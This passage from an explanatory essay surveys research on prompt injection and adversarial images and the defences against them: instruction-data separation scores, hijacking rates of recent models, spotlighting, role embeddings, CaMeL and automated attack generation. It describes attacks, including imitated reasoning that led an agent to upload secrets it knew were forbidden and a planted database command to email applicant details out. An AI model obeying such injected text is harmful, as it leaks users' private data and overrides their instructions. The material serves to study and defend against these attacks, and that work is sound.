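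The reminder probably worked better than the warning partly because of where it was placed. Models act on text that they process as their own reasoning, so attacks that imitate the style of that reasoning also work. In one of Ye and colleagues' trials, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands, and the agent noted in its reasoning that uploading secrets was forbidden. The agent still uploaded the file after processing the imitated reasoning.

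Gupta and Tembey tried to find out which internal signals accompany successful attacks. They adapted several probes to two newer models and measured how often each probe ranked an attack above harmless text.

| | Qwen3.6-35B: successful attacks | Qwen3.6-35B: failed attacks | Gemma 4 26B: successful attacks | Gemma 4 26B: failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 82% | 63% | 80% | 76% |
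| PIShield, a probe for injections | 64% | 90% | 82% | 98% |
| Dong and colleagues' probe for injections | 87% | 81% | 86% | 62% |

The first two rows favour misperception, because successful attacks looked more like text from a trusted role and less like injections. But the third probe is also designed to detect injections, and its signal was stronger when attacks succeeded, which would fit models noticing the injections and obeying them anyway. The successful and failed attacks used different texts, so wording alone could explain some of these differences. In addition, the role probe measured resemblance to system text, whereas Ye and colleagues measured resemblance to user text in their agent trials.

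Prompt injection may exploit an error of perception in some attacks and an error of judgement in others. An injection that imitates a trusted role can succeed by changing what the model perceives, while a plain command in a web page can succeed because the model never checks whether it should obey. A reminder to check should help much more against the plain command.

### How well do models separate instructions from data?

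Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a measure that needs only a model's outputs. Let s be the task, d the data and x an extra request, and let g be the model, which takes an instruction and some data. The separation score is

sep(g) = E[D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))],

where D measures how different two sets of possible outputs are and E is the average over many examples. A model that simply joined its two inputs together would behave the same wherever x appeared and would score zero.

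To estimate this, the researchers used extra requests with one-word answers that were unlikely to come up otherwise. In one example, the task was to classify the sentiment of a business report, and the extra request asked what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model answered the question. The practical score is

(answers only when x is in the instruction) / (all answers when x is in the instruction).

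The dataset has 9,160 examples. The table gives each model's score with a plain prompt and with the best of several prompts that marked the data and told the model not to obey it. The last column shows how often, with the plain prompt, the model answered the extra request when it was supposed to.

| | Separation, plain prompt | Separation, best prompt | Answered when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
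| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 89.5% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 36.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 56.9% | 56.9% | 46.7% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3% | 62.6% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% | 49.8% | 86.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 84.8% |
| Starling-7B | 14.0% | 39.5% | 86.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 30.0% | 36.3% | 50.4% |

With the plain prompt, the less capable model in each family did better. Zverev and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle to do two tasks at once, while stronger ones do both. GPT-4, for example, classified the report and then answered the question about crows. If this explanation is right, GPT-4's low score came from greater ability rather than worse perception.

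The plain test also put the data in the user's message, where models are trained to follow requests, so answering a harmless question there is hardly an error. GPT-4's score rose from 20.8% to 95.3% once the prompt told it which block to obey, which suggests that it had mostly lacked a rule. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it also wrote much of the dataset, and even with the rule it answered hundreds of questions that it should have ignored. Gemma-7B did not improve at all, so a clear rule isn't enough for every model.

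Retraining raised the average separation score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%. But the models then answered only 50.0% of the requests they should have answered, down from 67.8%. They had partly learned to ignore extra requests wherever those requests appeared.

### Newer models and their safeguards

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones resist injections much better on standard tests. According to TechFeed, the security firm Gray Swan, Anthropic and two government institutes developed a benchmark with 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. This is the test on which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5. According to Schneier on Security, the rate was 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, 2.6% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, 5.9% for Sonnet 5 and 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another developer. OpenAI's models, as noted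 earlier, hardly improved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

To tell whether a model itself has improved, we have to test it without the filters around it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives hijacking rates without safeguards of 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview. So the models did improve, but adding safeguards to Opus 4.8 cut its rate almost to zero, a much larger reduction than the one from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8. The blog cozypet notes that Anthropic found Opus 4.8 less robust to injection than Opus 4.7 when safeguards were off. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but that figure may include the effect of safeguards.

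The success of prompt injection also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Rates for a single attempt can make a model seem safer than it is. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%. If attempts on Opus 4.5 were independent, 100 of them would succeed with probability

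1 − (1 − 0.047)^100 ≈ 99%.

The real figure is far lower, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others. The average can therefore be low even when a few scenarios are easy to attack.

Developers also train new models specifically to resist injections, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from general capability. Ye and colleagues argue that such training mostly teaches models to recognise familiar attacks. In their agent tests, all but one of the models obeyed standard injections at most 2% of the time, but every model obeyed 56–70% of the time when imitated reasoning was added. They also cite evidence that attackers who adapt to a model often reach success rates near 100%, even when the model scores almost perfectly on benchmarks.

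### When capability makes injection easier

A more capable model can also be better at carrying out the attacker's task. The idea that larger models might be more vulnerable goes back at least to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest begun in 2022 to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. One winning entry was a test of prompt injection.

The Qwen3.5 models in Dong and colleagues' study show a similar pattern. Attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against the 2-billion-parameter model and 43.2% of the time against the 9-billion-parameter one. The smaller model completed only about half of its ordinary tasks, so it probably also failed at some of the tasks attackers gave it.

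Dividing each attack rate by the model's success rate on ordinary tasks roughly corrects for skill. This gives 15% for the smallest model, 46% for the middle one and 37% for the largest, so a lack of skill may explain only part of the difference in attack rates. The correction is too small if the attackers' tasks were harder than the ordinary ones.

A warning in the system prompt lowered the success rate of attacks on the largest model from 34.6% to 3.4%, but it made no real difference to the smallest model. So a larger model may be more likely to obey an injection by default, but also better at resisting one once it has a clear rule.

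### Instructions that a model should follow

Even a model that perceived roles perfectly would need judgement, because some instructions in data deserve to be followed. A user might ask an assistant to install a program using the steps on a web page, or to do whatever a colleague's email requests. Zverev and colleagues give the example of an email that invites its reader to a team event and asks for a confirmation. The assistant should reply if the user asked it to deal with the invitation, but not if the user asked only for a summary of the email.

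Gupta and Tembey cite the AgentDyn benchmark, where defences that seem effective in fixed tests also block helpful instructions from outside. Such a defence could score very well on Zverev and colleagues' measure, which is based on the assumption that a model should never obey instructions in the data.

Suppose that p is the probability that the user would want the model to follow an instruction, B is the benefit if so, and H is the harm if not. The model should follow the instruction only if

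pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H / (B + H).

If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, as it might be for uploading private files, p has to exceed 99.9%. If the harm and benefit are equal, p only has to exceed 50%. A model that mistakes a web page for the user will estimate p much too high. But a model that correctly identifies the web page still has to estimate p from the user's request and the likely consequences.

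Some people compare prompt injection to fraud. A commenter on Schneier's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026) recommends thinking of it like social engineering, in which criminals trick people into doing what they want. People often fall for fraudulent emails even when they know the emails came from outside their company.

Ye and colleagues have a good argument for fixing perception anyway. A model that can't reliably tell who wrote a piece of text has to treat every request to upload a file as suspect, including the user's own. The model's judgement, rather than the user, then determines which requests are acceptable. If the model could reliably tell roles apart, it could follow the user's direct requests without that suspicion and would need the harder judgement only for external text. Designers could enforce part of this separation outside the model, but something would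 still have to decide which instructions in external text the user wants followed.

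## What can correct a stage that reasoning cannot reach?

Developers can retrain or redesign a faulty stage, give the system another source of information that does not share the fault, or limit what the system can do when it is wrong. All three remedies have worked in tests, but each reduces accuracy or usefulness, or requires more computation. These drawbacks are often smaller for more capable models, so capability can make a repair more practical even if it does not remove the fault by itself.

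### Replacing the vision encoder

An encoder trained on attacked pictures is the most direct remedy for altered images, but it usually recognises ordinary pictures less well. In McDonald and colleagues' tests with written reasoning, the extensively trained Delta2-LLaVA made 9.5 more mistakes per 100 ordinary pictures than LLaVA-1.5 and 28.5 fewer per 100 attacked ones. If attackers alter a share q of all pictures, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall when

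28.5q > 9.5(1 − q), or q > 25%.

Most services probably face far fewer attacks than that. But attackers choose mistakes that serve their purposes, so those mistakes may do more harm than ordinary ones. If each does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 3%. Both thresholds are rough, because they come from only 200 pictures and from attacks calculated on other models.

More training might reduce the loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs, since Wang, Xie and colleagues trained an encoder against attacks from the start and it nearly matched OpenAI's original on such photographs. But it still failed on many attacked photographs, so a developer who adopted it would need other defences.

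### Marking text by its source

For prompt injection, the equivalent repair is to make the source of each word clearer to the model. The simplest version needs no retraining. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes replacing every space in an untrusted document with a special symbol and telling the model what the symbol means. This cut the success rate of simple injections against GPT-3.5 from about 50% to 3%. Rewriting the whole document in a standard computer encoding worked even better, but GPT-3.5 then made many more mistakes on ordinary tasks. GPT-4, a more capable model, could read the encoded text almost as well as plain text, so it could use this stronger defence.

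Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, put the mark into the model's numerical code for each word. Their design splits the list of numbers for a word into pairs and, if the word is part of the data, rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a).

The dot product of the two versions is a × (−b) + b × a = 0, so a word's vector in the data is always at right angles to its vector in an instruction. The rotation preserves the lengths and angles among data words, so the model can reuse what it has learned about how they relate. The rotation doesn't make the model larger, but the model needs further training to use it.

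The team trained six models this way on ordinary instructions, without showing them any attacks. They compared these with models that had only markers around the data and a prompt explaining the markers. The separation score, which measures how well a model ignores requests in its data, rose by 12 to 44 percentage points. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The benefit varied a lot between models. On the second set, attack success fell from 33.4% to 9.6% against Mistral 7B but hardly changed against Llama 2 7B.

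An experiment by Zverev and colleagues provides direct evidence on whether misperception causes obedience. When they gave injected words the code for instructions instead of the code for data, and changed nothing else, the model obeyed those words almost twice as often. The data code must therefore have been preventing some of the attacks.

An earlier design, *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024), adds a learned list of numbers to each word's code, with a different list for each role. In the ASIDE tests, it did little better than ordinary markers. A probe could separate instructions from data perfectly at the input, but this advantage mostly disappeared by the later layers.

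In *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, Kariyappa and Suh (2025) tested segment embeddings in models that they had also trained on injections. Fixed attacks almost never worked. They then optimised the attacks using the models' internals and compared three ways of marking roles. The ranges below cover two training methods.

| Success of optimised attacks | No defence | Markers around each section | Mark on every word at the input | Mark on every word at every layer |
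|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78% | 29–38% | 47–48% | 4–5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5% | 32–88% | 8–37% | 2–23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 13–77% | 4–20% | 3–11% |

Repeating the mark at every layer worked best for all three models, which fits the finding that a mark at the input fades. It added only about 0.005% to the largest model's parameter count. The attacks still succeeded up to 23% of the time.

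*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) goes further and limits how much the model can draw on untrusted text. In a language model, a score determines how strongly each position attends to each earlier one. The design subtracts a large number δ from that score when the model's own text or the user's text attends to untrusted text. This multiplies the untrusted text's relative weight by e^(−δ), or about 1/22,000 if δ is 10.

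One optimised attack succeeded 50.7% of the time against the original Llama-3-8B and 1.4% against the new design, but the same training without the new components also reduced the success rate to 3.2%. The components made more difference against a second optimised attack, which succeeded 48% of the time against the original, 20% after training alone and less than 2% with the full design.

The design would probably work less well on real web pages than it did in these results. In the training examples, the researchers labelled the injected command as untrusted and the document around it as trusted. A real application can usually detect only that the whole page came from outside. If it labels the whole page untrusted, the model can barely use the page, even when the user has asked for a summary. Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate text along with attacks.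 They tested usefulness only on general requests, so they did not measure this loss of legitimate text.

### A ruler for the model

A system can also get the right answer from a source that does not share the fault, as a person does by measuring the Müller-Lyer lines. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such aids, built for a competition in which models answered yes-or-no questions about illusions, some with a real difference and some without.

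Their software identified the illusion from words in the question and altered the picture to suit that illusion. In the Poggendorff illusion, a bar hides the middle of a sloping line, and people misjudge where the line comes out. The software fitted a straight line to the visible part and continued it across the bar. To compare two circles, it cut them out and laid one over the other, so that a ring showed if their sizes differed. Claude Opus 4.6 then answered from the altered picture.

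On the official set of 630 pictures, accuracy rose from 56.7% with simple processing to 73.1% with the full set of alterations. Adding special prompts and a majority vote over five answers raised it to 90.5%. The final system answered 98.6% of the original illusions correctly but only 82.4% of those with a real difference, so it was still biased towards the textbook answer.

The ruler-like part did not help with the Müller-Lyer figure, so the team used only a prompt for that figure. The prompt told the model to call the lines unequal only if the difference was "truly dramatic". This instruction favours the answer "equal", so it would produce errors whenever the difference was real but small. The team also avoided measuring the lines numerically, to comply with the competition's rules, but an agent outside the competition could count pixels.

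The software worked partly because it read the pixels directly, without using the model's encoder. Asking the same model again lacks that independence, and as with KataGo's search, repetition cannot cancel out an error that every answer shares. In a smaller test, Zha and colleagues found that voting over five answers improved accuracy by 3.4 points over a single answer, and voting over nine by only 3.7.

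Two different encoders might seem to solve this problem. Suppose that an attack fools the first encoder 90% of the time, and that when it does, it also fools the second with probability t. If the system answers only when the two agree, the attack succeeds with probability

0.9 × t.

Attacks succeed 9% of the time if t is 0.1 but 63% of the time if t is 0.7, so the second encoder adds little protection when t is high. Attacks calculated on public encoders often work on commercial models too, so t can be high, and an attacker may be able to raise it by targeting both encoders at once. Even without an attack, two encoders that each misread 5% of ordinary pictures will disagree on nearly 10% of them if their errors are unrelated.

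A second model can fail to catch an attack even if the altered pixels do not fool it directly. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) studied agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. The researchers altered an advertisement so that the agent's vision model would choose to click on it and give a plausible reason. They then gave the screenshot and the model's answer to a second model, which accepted the answer even when they made the check so strict that it often rejected harmless actions.

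In tests with fake cookie notices inside advertisements, a check of the web page's code caught the notices when the surrounding code labeled them as advertisements. The check failed on another type of banner that lacked this label. A second source therefore helps most when the attacker can't control the information in it.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

CaMeL, a design from 2025, accepts that a model may misread untrusted text and limits the consequences. Suppose that a user asks an assistant to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. Someone has planted a command in the applicant database to email the details to an outside address. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

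1. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the database. It writes a short program that fetches the records, summarises them and sends the summary to Julie.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the records and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
3. A quarantined model reads the records and writes the summary. The planted command may deceive this model, but the model has no tools, so it can only return a bad summary.
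4. The interpreter sends the summary to Julie. The program has no step for sending email, so the details do not go to the outside address.

Let u be the user's request and d the untrusted data. An ordinary agent chooses its action as g(u, d), so the data can influence any choice. CaMeL first writes a program P from u alone and then runs P(d). The data can affect the program's values and which branches run, but cannot add a new kind of action.

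An attacker could still do harm by altering a value, such as a recipient's address that the program takes from an email. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL's interpreter guards against this by tagging each value with where it came from and who may read it. A policy checks the tags before every tool call and might, for example, block private records from going to an address the user did not supply. Somebody has to write these policies, and a policy that is too strict will block legitimate messages.

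In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where a coordinating agent gives jobs to several others. They switched the policies off, so only the separation of planning from data protected the agents. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from older models such as GPT-4.1, whose rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. Even without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, though the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks and better ones might have worked.

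All the remaining successful attacks had the same cause. In the applicant example, the coordinating agent includes the summary in its message to the agent that handles notifications. That agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model reads the planted command and adds an email to its program. Each agent follows CaMeL's rules, but passing the text between them turns data into instructions. When the researchers sent instructions and data separately, no attack succeeded.

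CaMeL's main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points, though by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a program before the agent had seen any data. If an email shows that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can add it, but CaMeL can add it only if its program already allows for it. CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used about 2.8 times as many tokens as an undefended agent on a typical task.

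Operating a computer is harder still, because the planning model has to anticipate what might appear on a screen it cannot see. The programs in Foerster and colleagues' version contained about 40 branches on average. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without CaMeL, the protected system completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. Replacing the model that read the screen made little difference, but better planning models completed noticeably more tasks. Greater capability therefore helps here by reducing how much task performance is lost to the protection, but it does not make the vision model harder to deceive. The altered advertisements worked against this protected system by steering it down a branch its program already contained.

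### When AI systems do the research

A system that could do research might repair itself by noticing that it fails on certain inputs, tracing the errors to one stage, and then retraining that stage or building a tool to work around it. People built similar tools for themselves when they invented rulers and calipers. Unlike people, an AI system can also have its vision encoder retrained or replaced.

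Unlike longer reasoning, retraining the faulty stage could help even when the encoder loses the evidence. But to do this itself, the system would need access to its own weights, enough computation to retrain them and a reason to suspect that stage.

AI systems already contribute to such repairs. Zha and colleagues showed the illusions to Claude Opus, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked them for ways to alter the pictures. About 60% of the methods in the final system came directly from the models, including the idea of laying one shape over the other. Zhang, Huang and Gu used Claude to write documents, along with correct answers, for training their model to resist injections. The AI systems gave skilled help in both cases, but people had already identified the weakness and chosen the general approach, so neither case is an example of a system repairing itself.

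Attackers can use the same skills. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write injections and improve them using only feedback on which ones succeeded. On an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped every attack in a fixed benchmark, but the adapted attacks succeeded 28% of the time. Of five defences that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, only Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may call, withstood the adapted ones. Defenders can also use such a program to find weaknesses before attackers do and to generate the good attacks that adversarial training needs.

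Equal gains in skill do not necessarily cancel out. Suppose that a system has 20 weaknesses. The defender finds and repairs each one with probability p before release, and an attacker then finds each remaining one with the same probability. The chance that the attacker finds at least one is

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^20.

This is 85% if p = 0.9 but only 18% if p = 0.99. When both sides are very skilled, the defender benefits from going first because little is left for the attacker to find.

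That result depends on repairs that last and do not create new weaknesses. KataGo's developers repaired its known weakness to ring attacks more than once, but new versions of the attack still beat it. If AI-designed repairs also fail against new versions of an attack, finding weaknesses faster will not be enough. Restrictions like those in CaMeL and Progent have an advantage because they can block an action even if the attack is new.
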